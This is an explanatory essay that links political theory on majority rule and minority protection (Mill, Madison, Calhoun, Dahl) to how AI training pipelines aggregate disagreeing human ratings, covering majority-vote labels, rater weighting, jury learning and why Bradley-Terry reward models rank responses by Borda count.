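Even when people are free in private matters, a society still has to make many decisions together. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepted that the majority must win these decisions, but denied that the minority should therefore have no representatives. He distinguished government of the whole people by all of them, equally represented, from government by a mere majority. He thought existing democracies were of the second kind.

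They did not even guarantee that the majority would rule. Suppose 51% of the voters in every district elect the winning candidate, and 51% of the members of parliament then pass a law. The law may have the support of only about 26% of voters. Mill called this rule by a majority of the majority.

Mill's remedy was a voting system devised by Thomas Hare, an English lawyer. Dividing the number of voters by the number of seats gives a quota, and any candidate who reaches it wins a seat. Voters can support candidates from anywhere in the country, so a scattered minority can combine its votes. Each voter ranks several candidates. If a voter's favourite already has enough votes, or has no chance of winning, the ballot passes to the next name.

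Suppose 100 voters, divided 60 to 40 on every question, elect ten representatives. If they vote in ten districts that each contain six voters from the larger group and four from the smaller, the larger group wins every seat. Under Hare's system, the quota for a seat is ten votes, so the larger group wins six seats and the smaller group wins four.

Mill expected the four minority members to influence the majority's representatives, who would have to answer their arguments face to face and would sometimes discover that they themselves were wrong. He thought societies stagnate when their strongest power has no rival, and that a democracy needs somewhere for unpopular opinions to gather support. But six members can still outvote four, and Mill conceded that the numerical majority would keep absolute power if it chose to use it. This fell short of his own standard that a constitution should make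 rulers unable to abuse power, whatever their intentions.

### Extra votes for the educated

To close this gap, Mill made an openly elitist proposal to give some people more votes than others. He argued that everyone should have a voice, but that the opinion of a wiser or better person is worth more, and he called equal voting "in principle wrong". Until reliable examinations existed, he would have used occupation as a rough measure of intelligence, ranking employers above labourers, foremen above ordinary workers and bankers above tradesmen. He would also have given extra votes to university graduates and members of the professions.

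Mill rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes and wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn them by passing an examination. But he would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, to those who paid no taxes, and to anyone who had recently received poor relief. These rules would have excluded many of the people with the least power to protect themselves by other means.

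*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes the view, held by some commentators, that plural voting was a temporary measure for the transition to universal suffrage. Mill's own words support this objection, since he said he would defend the principle even if equal suffrage worked as well as anyone could hope. According to *Plural voting and popular government in Victorian Britain* (2026), other Victorians also combined plural voting with a belief in popular sovereignty.

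Mill's main fear was class legislation, laws that serve the class in power at everyone else's expense. Manual workers would form the majority under universal suffrage, and he wanted the educated to be able to resist them. But he held that those with extra votes must never outweigh the rest of the community. If 40 educated voters faced 60 workers, no more than 20 of the 40 could have a second vote, so the educated could win only by persuading some of the workers. Mill hoped each side would be strong enough to help a reasonable proposal win but too weak to force through an unreasonable one.

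Giving educated people extra votes makes some sense for questions with a correct answer, if education helps people find it. Where interests conflict, education gives nobody a better claim to win. The scheme also protects only one minority, the educated. A poor or despised minority would have fewer votes per person than its opponents and would be worse off than under equal voting.

### Many factions, or a veto for each

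James Madison, one of the main framers of the United States Constitution, had looked to the variety of a large society to protect minorities. In *Federalist 10* (1787), he defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the community. He thought nobody could remove the causes of faction without destroying liberty or giving all citizens the same opinions. In *Federalist 51*, he argued that an unjust majority is unlikely to form in a society with enough different kinds of citizens. Unlike Rousseau, who had needed citizens to be alike, Madison relied on their differing in many ways at once.

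This works while majorities are temporary alliances, because people who vote together now may oppose each other later. It doesn't protect a minority of 40 people from a majority of 60 who always vote together.

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, wanted a guarantee for that situation. In a work published after his death in 1850, he proposed that each major interest in society vote separately and that a law need the consent of all of them, which he called a concurrent majority. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* quotes his demand that each interest have either a voice in making the laws or "a veto on their execution".

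Calhoun wanted to protect the white South, a minority in the nation, and its interest in slavery. Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes that the Confederate constitution later embodied his theories. Enslaved people had neither a vote nor a veto in his scheme, so it protected slaveholders from the national majority but gave the people they enslaved no protection from them. Anyone who gives vetoes to groups has to decide which groups get one, and the most powerful minorities are usually the best placed to be chosen.

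### Dahl on intensity

None of these writers gave a precise account of when a minority's loss is too great. The American political scientist Robert Dahl attempted one in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), where he asked what should happen when a majority mildly prefers one policy and a minority strongly prefers another. The table shows three ways the same 60 to 40 vote could arise. A person's stake is how much they would gain if their side won, on a scale from 0 to 1.

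| | Stake of each of the 60 | Stake of each of the 40 | Total for the 60 | Total for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority barely cares | 1 | 0.2 | 60 | 8 |
| Both sides care | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Majority barely cares | 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 40 |

Majority rule gives the same result in every row. In the last row, that result gives the majority a total gain of 12 and the minority a total loss of 40, as in the choice between the blunt joke and the gentle joke. With this split, the minority's total is higher whenever each of its members has more than one and a half times as much at stake as each member of the majority.

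Dahl thought an indifferent majority overriding an intense minority was the closest modern equivalent of the tyranny Madison feared. He doubted that any constitutional rule could identify such cases. Nobody can observe intensity directly, although people reveal something about it through the time and money they are willing to spend and the risks they are willing to take. The existing safeguards in the United States were poorly suited to protecting intense minorities. Each state has two senators, for instance, which gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care more than anyone else.

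Even accurate measurements of intensity would leave a moral problem. Slaveholders cared a great deal about keeping slavery, but that gave them no claim to keep it. Intensity is a better guide when a decision mostly affects the people who feel strongly than when they feel strongly about controlling somebody else.

### Five protective devices

Most protections for minorities are versions of five devices: rights that are not put to a vote, requirements for a supermajority or a group's consent, proportional representation, weighting preferences by intensity, and separate decisions for separate groups.

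Rights remove a question from the vote. A constitution may guarantee freedom of worship and let courts strike down any law that violates it. This is the strongest protection for whatever is on the list of rights, but it protects nothing else. Somebody also has to write and interpret the list, and people who disagree about policy also disagree about rights. The more broadly judges interpret the list, the less voters can decide. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, later showed that even very limited individual rights can conflict with what everyone prefers.

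A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority for any change, often two thirds of the votes. Calhoun's scheme is stricter and requires every recognised group to agree. Either rule forces the majority to bargain with some of its opponents. But it also lets a minority block changes that would do it no harm, and demand concessions in return for its consent. Another problem with group consent is that whoever speaks for a group may not share the views of all its members.

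Proportional representation gives a minority seats and a chance to speak, but how much this helps depends on how the rest of the assembly divides. If no party has a majority, a party with a fifth of the seats may be able to join a government and get much of what it wants. If 60% of the members are united against it, the party can only argue. Bargaining is also slower with more parties, and sometimes a small party gains far more influence than its votes would justify because nobody can govern without it.

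Weighting by intensity gives more say to people who care more. People may exaggerate if simply asked how much they care, so the usual solution is to give everyone a limited budget to spread over many decisions. In quadratic voting, a method that the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, casting k votes on one question uses k² credits, so five votes use 25 credits and leave fewer for other questions. If 40 people each cast five votes and 60 people each cast one, the 40 win by 200 to 60. The method is complex, and an organised group may coordinate its spending. A group under attack on many fronts may also run out of credits, and if people can buy credits with money, the rich will have more say.

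Separate decisions let each group or person have their own outcome. Federal states let their members set some laws separately, and Mill's harm principle leaves private life to the individual. Nobody has to lose, provided the decision can be divided and one group's choice does not affect the others. But dividing a country into smaller units can create new minorities inside them. Madison warned that if Rhode Island stood alone, its majorities would oppress people so often that the factions themselves would call for an outside power. Racial segregation in American states later showed how badly a local majority can treat people when the national majority does not intervene.

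Applied to the 60/40 example, the devices lead to different results:

| Device | Result | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right not to receive the blunt joke | Gentle joke | 0.88 |
| Two-thirds majority for any change | Gentle joke if the model now refuses or tells the gentle joke; blunt joke if it now tells the blunt one | 0.88 or 0.60 |
| Proportional committee of ten | Blunt joke, by six votes to four | 0.60 |
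| Votes weighted by true stakes | Gentle joke, by 40 to 12 | 0.88 |
| Separate responses for each group | Blunt joke for the 60, gentle joke for the 40 | 1.00 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the result depends on what the model does before the vote. If it currently refuses, all 100 raters will vote to replace the refusal with the gentle joke, and the 60 who would then like to move on to the blunt one won't have enough votes. If the model already tells the blunt joke, only 40 raters want to change it, so it stays. The rule protects the minority only from changes, so it doesn't help people whom the present arrangement harms.

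### The majoritarian reply

Defenders of majority rule have emphasized this bias. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, accept that two areas must be protected from majorities: individual liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote, and the democratic process itself, because a majority could otherwise change the rules to stay in power. Argentina's Peronists did so after winning the 1946 election. They impeached and removed three of the five Supreme Court judges and made it a crime to "disrespect" the government.

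The two political scientists argue that majorities should decide elections and ordinary legislation. In Thailand in 2023, opposition parties formed a coalition with 312 of the 500 seats in the elected house, but 250 military-appointed senators kept it out of government. They also object to the filibuster in the United States Senate, which lets a minority of senators block ordinary bills. Besides protecting a minority from the majority, a veto of this kind can let the minority decide for everyone.

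The people who gain from such rules are often already powerful. Outgoing rulers and wealthy elites have frequently written protections for themselves into new constitutions, and slaveholders and later segregationists used such protections in the American South. Dahl made the related complaint in 1956 that rules obstructing majorities favour some minorities over others, with no assurance that the favoured ones have the most at stake.

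The political scientist Barry Weingast has defended the vetoes on practical grounds. He argues that powerful minorities may overthrow a democracy that threatens their vital interests, as Chilean landowners helped to do when they supported the coup of 1973. On this view, a democracy may need unfair protections to survive. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have few such vetoes and are among the most stable democracies, each scoring at least 97 out of 100 on Freedom House's index in 2024.

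Those examples show that some democracies can do without most vetoes, but they are weaker evidence that every democracy can, because these countries are rich and have strong legal protections for civil liberties. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves say that low inequality and overlapping social identities make losing an election less dangerous. A country with two hostile and permanent blocs lacks that advantage.

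They largely exempt proportional representation from their criticism, and favour it because it makes governments more likely to reflect a real majority. When the leading candidate in each district wins, a party can take a majority of seats without a majority of votes, as the Bharatiya Janata Party did in India in 2014 with 31% of the vote. Mill had the same complaint about the British Parliament.

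Having courts enforce rights is more contentious. Waldron, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), pointed out that judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Giving the final decision to a court therefore replaces the votes of many people with the votes of a few. His argument applies to societies with a working legislature and a general commitment to rights. He acknowledged that it might not hold where a majority is prejudiced against an isolated group.

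Waldron also objected to calling every defeat tyranny. People who lose a vote on a minority's rights may not belong to that minority, and members of the minority may vote with the winners. The danger of tyranny is greatest when the people who lose the vote are also the ones whose rights or interests the decision damages. The 40 raters who dislike the blunt joke are in this position, although the joke harms them far less than losing a right would.

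Most ordinary disputes over taste would fall among the matters that Levitsky and Ziblatt leave to majorities. A group that always loses these disputes can expect representation, but no veto. But when a decision can be divided so that each group gets its own outcome, a majoritarian has no good reason to object. The 60 can have their blunt joke without giving it to the other 40, so neither group needs a veto.

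## Majority vote on individual labels

Most training data gives each item a single label, so it can't represent separate outcomes like those that would satisfy both groups in the 60/40 example. The oldest way to produce the label is a majority vote among several raters. Developers first used it for simpler tasks, such as sorting photographs and flagging abusive comments, and now use it for comparisons between chatbot responses. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 48 that used a simple majority. For another 27, developers brought in extra annotators to settle disagreements, while eight teams held meetings and nine discarded disputed items.

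### Voting as a filter for error

The case for voting assumes that each item has a correct answer, which raters sometimes miss. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of several raters is more reliable than a single rater. The table shows how often the majority mislabels an item if each rater independently mislabels one in five.

| Raters per item | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
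| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

If a developer keeps every rater's label, a fifth of the labels will be wrong no matter how many raters there are. A model may average out some of these errors during training, but the developer also needs reliable labels to test it.

Studies of medical images show the benefit of combining labels. In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020), twelve pathologists marked dividing cells in images of tissue. The researchers compared each pathologist with the majority using F1, a score that equals 1 for a perfect match and falls with missed cells and false alarms. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. Models trained on several experts' labels performed better and more consistently than models trained on one expert's. Scoring against the majority is somewhat circular, because a pathologist who spotted cells that the others overlooked would have scored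 badly. But a cell is either dividing or it isn't, so much of the disagreement was probably error. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) reports that systems for detecting objects in images also improved when the researchers used agreement between annotators to clean the data.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to majority voting for contested tasks but calls the majority approach highly successful in image classification.

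Voting can also make sense for contested material if the developer wants raters to apply a particular rule. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which give raters one definition of hate speech to apply, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for their own judgement. Under prescriptive guidelines, a rater who uses a different definition, even a reasonable one, has made a mistake, because the people who wrote the guidelines have already decided what counts as hateful. If the guidelines are descriptive, a vote discards the variety of opinion the developer wanted to collect.

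### Weighting raters by reliability

A simple vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates raters' error rates without an answer key. As Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe it, the method looks for the most likely "true" label while allowing for annotators' errors. It works in four steps:

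1. Take the majority's answer as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater gives each answer for each true label.
3. Recalculate how likely each possible true label is, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step uses the formula

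P(true label is k) ∝ p(k) · π₁(k, l₁) · π₂(k, l₂) · … · πₙ(k, lₙ)

Here p(k) is the share of all items whose true label is k, lⱼ is rater j's answer, and πⱼ(k, lⱼ) is the chance that rater j gives this answer when the true label is k. If there are two equally common labels and each rater is equally accurate on both, the formula amounts to a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), which is zero for a rater who answers at random, about 0.4 at 60% accuracy, and about 2.2 at 90%. One rater with 90% accuracy can therefore outvote five with 60% accuracy.

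This is useful when some raters are rushing or guessing. But the method measures a rater's reliability by agreement with an estimated truth, and that estimate starts from the majority's labels. A rater who consistently sees things differently will therefore look much like one who makes many mistakes.

### A fifth of raters who vote together

Suppose 100 raters each judge the same 1,000 comments. Everyone agrees that 100 are offensive and 800 are harmless. The remaining 100 contain a kind of remark about an ethnic group that 20 raters always find offensive and the other 80 never do. A majority vote labels all 100 of these comments harmless. A moderation system trained on those labels will let such remarks through every time, and people like those 20 raters will see all of them.

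Dawid and Skene's method doesn't change this result. It estimates that the 80 raters never make a mistake, while the 20 appear to raise false alarms on 100 of the 900 comments that the majority calls harmless, a rate of 11%. The method then gives their warnings less weight on every other comment. If one of the 20 calls a new comment offensive, the method raises the odds that it is offensive about ninefold. It would raise them about a hundredfold if the same warning came from a rater with a 1% false-alarm rate. A developer who removes the least reliable raters might drop all 20, although they all answered honestly and consistently.

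In practice, each item usually gets only a few raters. Voting removes a minority's view at the same rate as random error of the same size, so the table of wrong labels also shows how often dissenters will be in the majority among the raters drawn. If the developer draws raters at random, this will happen on 10.4% of the disputed comments with three raters, 5.8% with five, and 2.0% with nine.

Small panels also produce inconsistent data. Davani and colleagues point out that two sentences containing the same offensive phrase can receive opposite labels because different people judged them, which adds noise to what the model learns. A developer can fix the inconsistency by using more raters per item, but the minority then loses the few labels it won when its members happened to make up most of a panel.

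In the 60/40 example, majority labels record the winner of each pair, but not whether the vote was 60 to 40 or unanimous. A model trained on these labels has no evidence that anybody disliked the blunt joke.

Such losses can add up for the same person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, who therefore gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

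### How well majority labels represent raters

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely majority labels match the views of individual annotators in three datasets, which covered hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and six emotions. It compared each annotator's labels with the majority's on the same items using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

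The majority labels for joy matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and about a third of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment data also had very low agreement with the majority. These scores probably overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the low scores may belong to annotators who were careless or misunderstood the task.

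They also looked for differences between social groups in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This gap was statistically significant, but the typical spread within each group was about five times as large. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Gordon and colleagues' results only partly support this. They trained a standard model on combined toxicity ratings and measured how far its predictions were from individual annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for White ones. But the error was slightly lower for Asian annotators than for White ones, and lower for women (0.86) than for men (0.94). Which groups lose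 out seems to depend on the task and on who labelled the data.

### Models that predict each rater

A developer can postpone the vote until after training. Davani and colleagues built a model with a separate output for each annotator. It predicted how everyone in the pool would label a new post, and they used the majority prediction as the label. The outputs shared most of the network, so each one benefited from posts that other annotators had labelled. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for an ordinary model.

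They tested the approach on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. It predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 against 57.3. On the emotion data, it did better on only two of six emotions, or four after the researchers excluded annotators with few labels. More usefully, its predicted votes gave a better indication of where people would disagree, so a platform could send those posts to a human moderator.

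Jury learning also lets the developer decide whose predicted votes count. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

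In tests on 5,000 comments, Gordon and colleagues reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.90 points to 0.61, and from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators. A version that used only annotators' demographic groups had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a good reason not to treat a group as having one opinion.

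The team also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, which was 74% White, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. This is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but the study had no independent standard for which classifications were better. A jury still combines its members' ratings into one verdict, so a minority depends on the developer to give it enough seats.

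Fleisig and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem. Gârbacea cites their work as evidence that models can predict the majority's preferences well and still be systematically wrong about minority annotators. An overall accuracy score can hide these errors because it mostly measures accuracy on the majority.

### Effects on language models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how different label rules affect a language model's behaviour. It builds on earlier work such as DICES, a 2023 dataset for testing conversational AI, which treats disagreement between raters as useful information about safety. The team asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, with about three people rating each response. In 85% of cases, the raters did not all give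 the same score.

The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each method reduced the models' toxicity scores, compared with no training on the ratings.

| Rule for disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
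| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

A majority vote was barely better than using a single rater. Keeping only unanimous items did worst, possibly because it discarded most of the data. Keeping every rating gave the models about three ratings per item, which could explain some of its advantage. But averaging produces only one label per item and worked almost as well. A likelier explanation is that a majority label doesn't record how strongly the minority objected. If two raters give a response a toxicity score of 1 and the third gives it a 5, the majority's score is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

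The experiment is good evidence that the label rule changes what a model does, but weaker evidence about fairness to minorities. It measured toxicity as judged by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A rule that gave extra influence to the most easily offended raters might have done well on this measure, whether or not those raters belonged to a minority that deserved more weight.

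### Letting raters accept several responses

Some disagreement appears only because raters have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and government. Three participants judged each prompt. They each saw three responses and could accept any number of them, including none, giving a short reason for each decision.

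For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Choosing one winner would therefore discard a response that most of them accepted. For example, on a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and office norms. For 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so the winner would depend on how the developer broke the tie.

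Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test, close to the 79% observed. The study therefore shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but the 79% figure doesn't show that they agreed on which ones. Under a stricter test, all three participants accepted the same two or more responses for 21.5% of prompts, against about 18% expected by chance.

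The sample was also small, and 15 of the 20 participants were women. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so people with no connection to a region may have judged questions about it. They present the study as diagnosing a measurement problem, and they did not try to estimate Malaysian opinion or train a model on the results.

Even so, the format could make a large difference in the 60/40 example. The 60 would probably accept both jokes, and the 40 would accept the gentle joke and the refusal. The gentle joke would then have 100 acceptances, the blunt joke 60 and the refusal 40. Counting acceptances can thus reveal a compromise that would lose a vote between the two jokes. But the result depends on how strict people are. If everyone accepted only their favourite, the blunt joke would win again by 60 to 40.

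### Telling disagreement from error

In the case of the dissenting fifth, the vote totals would look much the same if all 100 raters made random mistakes one time in five. But random mistakes would lead each rater to mark about 20 of the 100 disputed comments as offensive, whereas here 20 raters mark all of them and 80 mark none. Developers can see this difference only if they record who gave each label. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge developers to publish individual labels, preferably anonymized, along with information about annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly.

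Researchers can also measure annotators' consistency directly by showing someone the same item twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated each annotator's consistency to separate stable opinions from noise, then tested models against the stable opinions instead of a single combined label. Performance on a toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from leaving dissenters out of the test. Gordon and colleagues' later paper on juries reports that when a comment was classed as toxic, more than a third of annotators disagreed on average, even after correcting for noise.

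Consistency is useful evidence, but someone who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake twice. Written reasons, like those in the Malaysian study, can help identify such cases. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree with one another. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce a group that agrees on many items, although a shared misreading could.

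These methods need many labels from each person. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) leaves out annotators who contributed fewer than 20 labels. In the emotion data, Davani and colleagues found that some annotators never used the label for a given emotion, so the model could not learn when they would use it. To find out whether dissent is stable, a developer has to plan for this when assigning the work, for example by giving each rater more items and repeating some of them.

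### Who the raters are

No aggregation rule can include a view that none of the raters holds. If a fifth of the population objects to a remark, about half of randomly chosen panels of three will contain nobody who objects, and keeping every label would not help in those cases. The whole pool of raters can also be too small. A random group of 18 people, the number who labelled the hate-speech posts, has about a 70% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population.

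Real annotator pools are rarely random. Davani and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to be young, and that older adults can have distinct views on language about ageing. They also describe a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Outsiders often can't check for such gaps. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, gave no demographic information about annotators, and only three reported annotators' political leanings.

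Recruiting a wider range of people helps, but a majority vote can still discard what the new recruits say. Letting a few people stand for a whole group is also risky, because members of the group may disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White raters. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement.

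Raters can also choose only from the responses they are shown. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind *Diverging Preferences*) that compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in five countries. The models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. If a developer uses such models to write both responses in a comparison, the two may share an outlook that some raters reject. Those raters can only pick the one they dislike less, and the dataset will record it as their preference.

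## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Developers can also keep every comparison, including those from raters in the minority, instead of taking a vote on each item. The reward model's scores then resolve the disagreement. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for raters whose preferences differ.

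The result covers more than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and any passing lapse of attention.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the other scores.

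Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training chooses the scores that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

−P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))

If r(y) rises slightly, the term for one pair changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, no small change to any score can reduce the total. For each response y, these differences must therefore add up to zero:

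Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), summed over every response z other than y

This first-order condition means that the model must predict each response's total wins correctly, even if it gets the individual contests wrong. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of other responses gives the Borda count of y.

To see why the two rankings match, we can also compare y with itself, which adds one half to each side. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response with more total wins must have a higher score.

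Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Those early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula described how people choose. The equation holds even if the formula doesn't describe their choices, so the result applies to raters with opposed preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result on artificial data. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. All raters valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued each one at double its number and the other half valued it at zero. The mean value therefore rises steadily, but the Borda count falls by almost half at 0.8. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count. Real reward models are less flexible because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses, which can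 cause further errors.

### Borda count in the 60/40 example

In the 60/40 example, the gentle joke has the highest Borda count. Each cell in the middle columns shows the share of raters who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | Over a | Over b | Over c | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt joke (a) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gentle joke (b) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
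| Refusal (c) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The blunt joke loses even though it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer the gentle joke to the blunt one, but only 40% do, and that 78% prefer the blunt joke to the refusal, but only 60% do. Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each response.

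The Borda count scores a response by its place in each rater's ranking, which serves as a rough substitute for how much the rater cares. The 60 raters who prefer the blunt joke rank it one place above the gentle one, while the other 40 rank it two places below. The gentle joke wins because it is ahead by a total of 80 places among the 40 and behind by only 60 among the 60.

If the developer removes the refusal, each side can rank one remaining response only one place above the other, and the blunt joke wins by 60 to 40. The minority's protection depended on including the refusal, even though nobody ranked it first.

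The outcome also depends on how often that response is sampled. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal sampling, where the Borda count becomes the chance of beating a response drawn from the distribution used for the comparisons. When the two jokes appear equally often, the gentle joke wins only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A language model usually writes the responses that raters compare, so how often it produces each kind of response can determine which group's preference prevails.

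Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each possible answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking of the answers could change for 306 of the 1,519 questions, and the winning answer could change for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. These were simulated comparisons between survey answers, not real ratings of chatbot responses, but they suggest that the problem, which collecting more data does not remove, also occurs outside contrived examples.

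Halpern and colleagues show that if a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, the scores instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The blunt joke wins two, the gentle joke one and the refusal none. Whether the developer keeps all the labels or only the majority's therefore decides which joke wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can also make the scores agree with pairwise majorities.

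The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer the refusal to the gentle joke, the gentle joke's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.595, and the blunt joke wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could manipulate a reward model in this way. Raters would need to know roughly how others will answer. Most contractors have little reason to try this, but an organised group that cares about the result might.

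### When Borda and mean utility differ

The gentle joke also has the highest mean utility in the example, 0.88 against 0.6 for the blunt joke. But a Borda winner does not always maximize mean utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case where it does not. A company trains a chatbot to help American high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Some possible responses describe the Pell Grant, government aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is a small improvement for most students but a serious loss for those who need the money to attend college. Mentioning the grant has a higher mean benefit but a lower Borda count.

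The mistake here is to favour a majority that barely cares. Borda can also make the opposite mistake, as another of their examples shows:

| Option | Value to raters | Mean | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| Second | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Third | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

The first option has by far the highest mean and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, yet the second wins under Borda. The comparisons are almost the same as in the 60/40 example, where the compromise was the best choice. Borda favours the compromise in both cases, regardless of how much people value it.

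No other method of fitting scores could reliably do better using only such comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with two options and two equally common kinds of rater. The first option is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the others, a mean of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the others, a mean of −1. Half the raters prefer each option in both populations, so the comparisons are identical, but the option with the higher mean is different. Any method that always returns the same ranking for the same data must be wrong about one population.

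The running example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the 60 valued the gentle joke at 0.2 instead of 0.8. They would still rank it second, so the comparisons and fitted scores would stay the same. But the gentle joke's mean utility would fall to 0.52, and the blunt joke would now have the higher mean.

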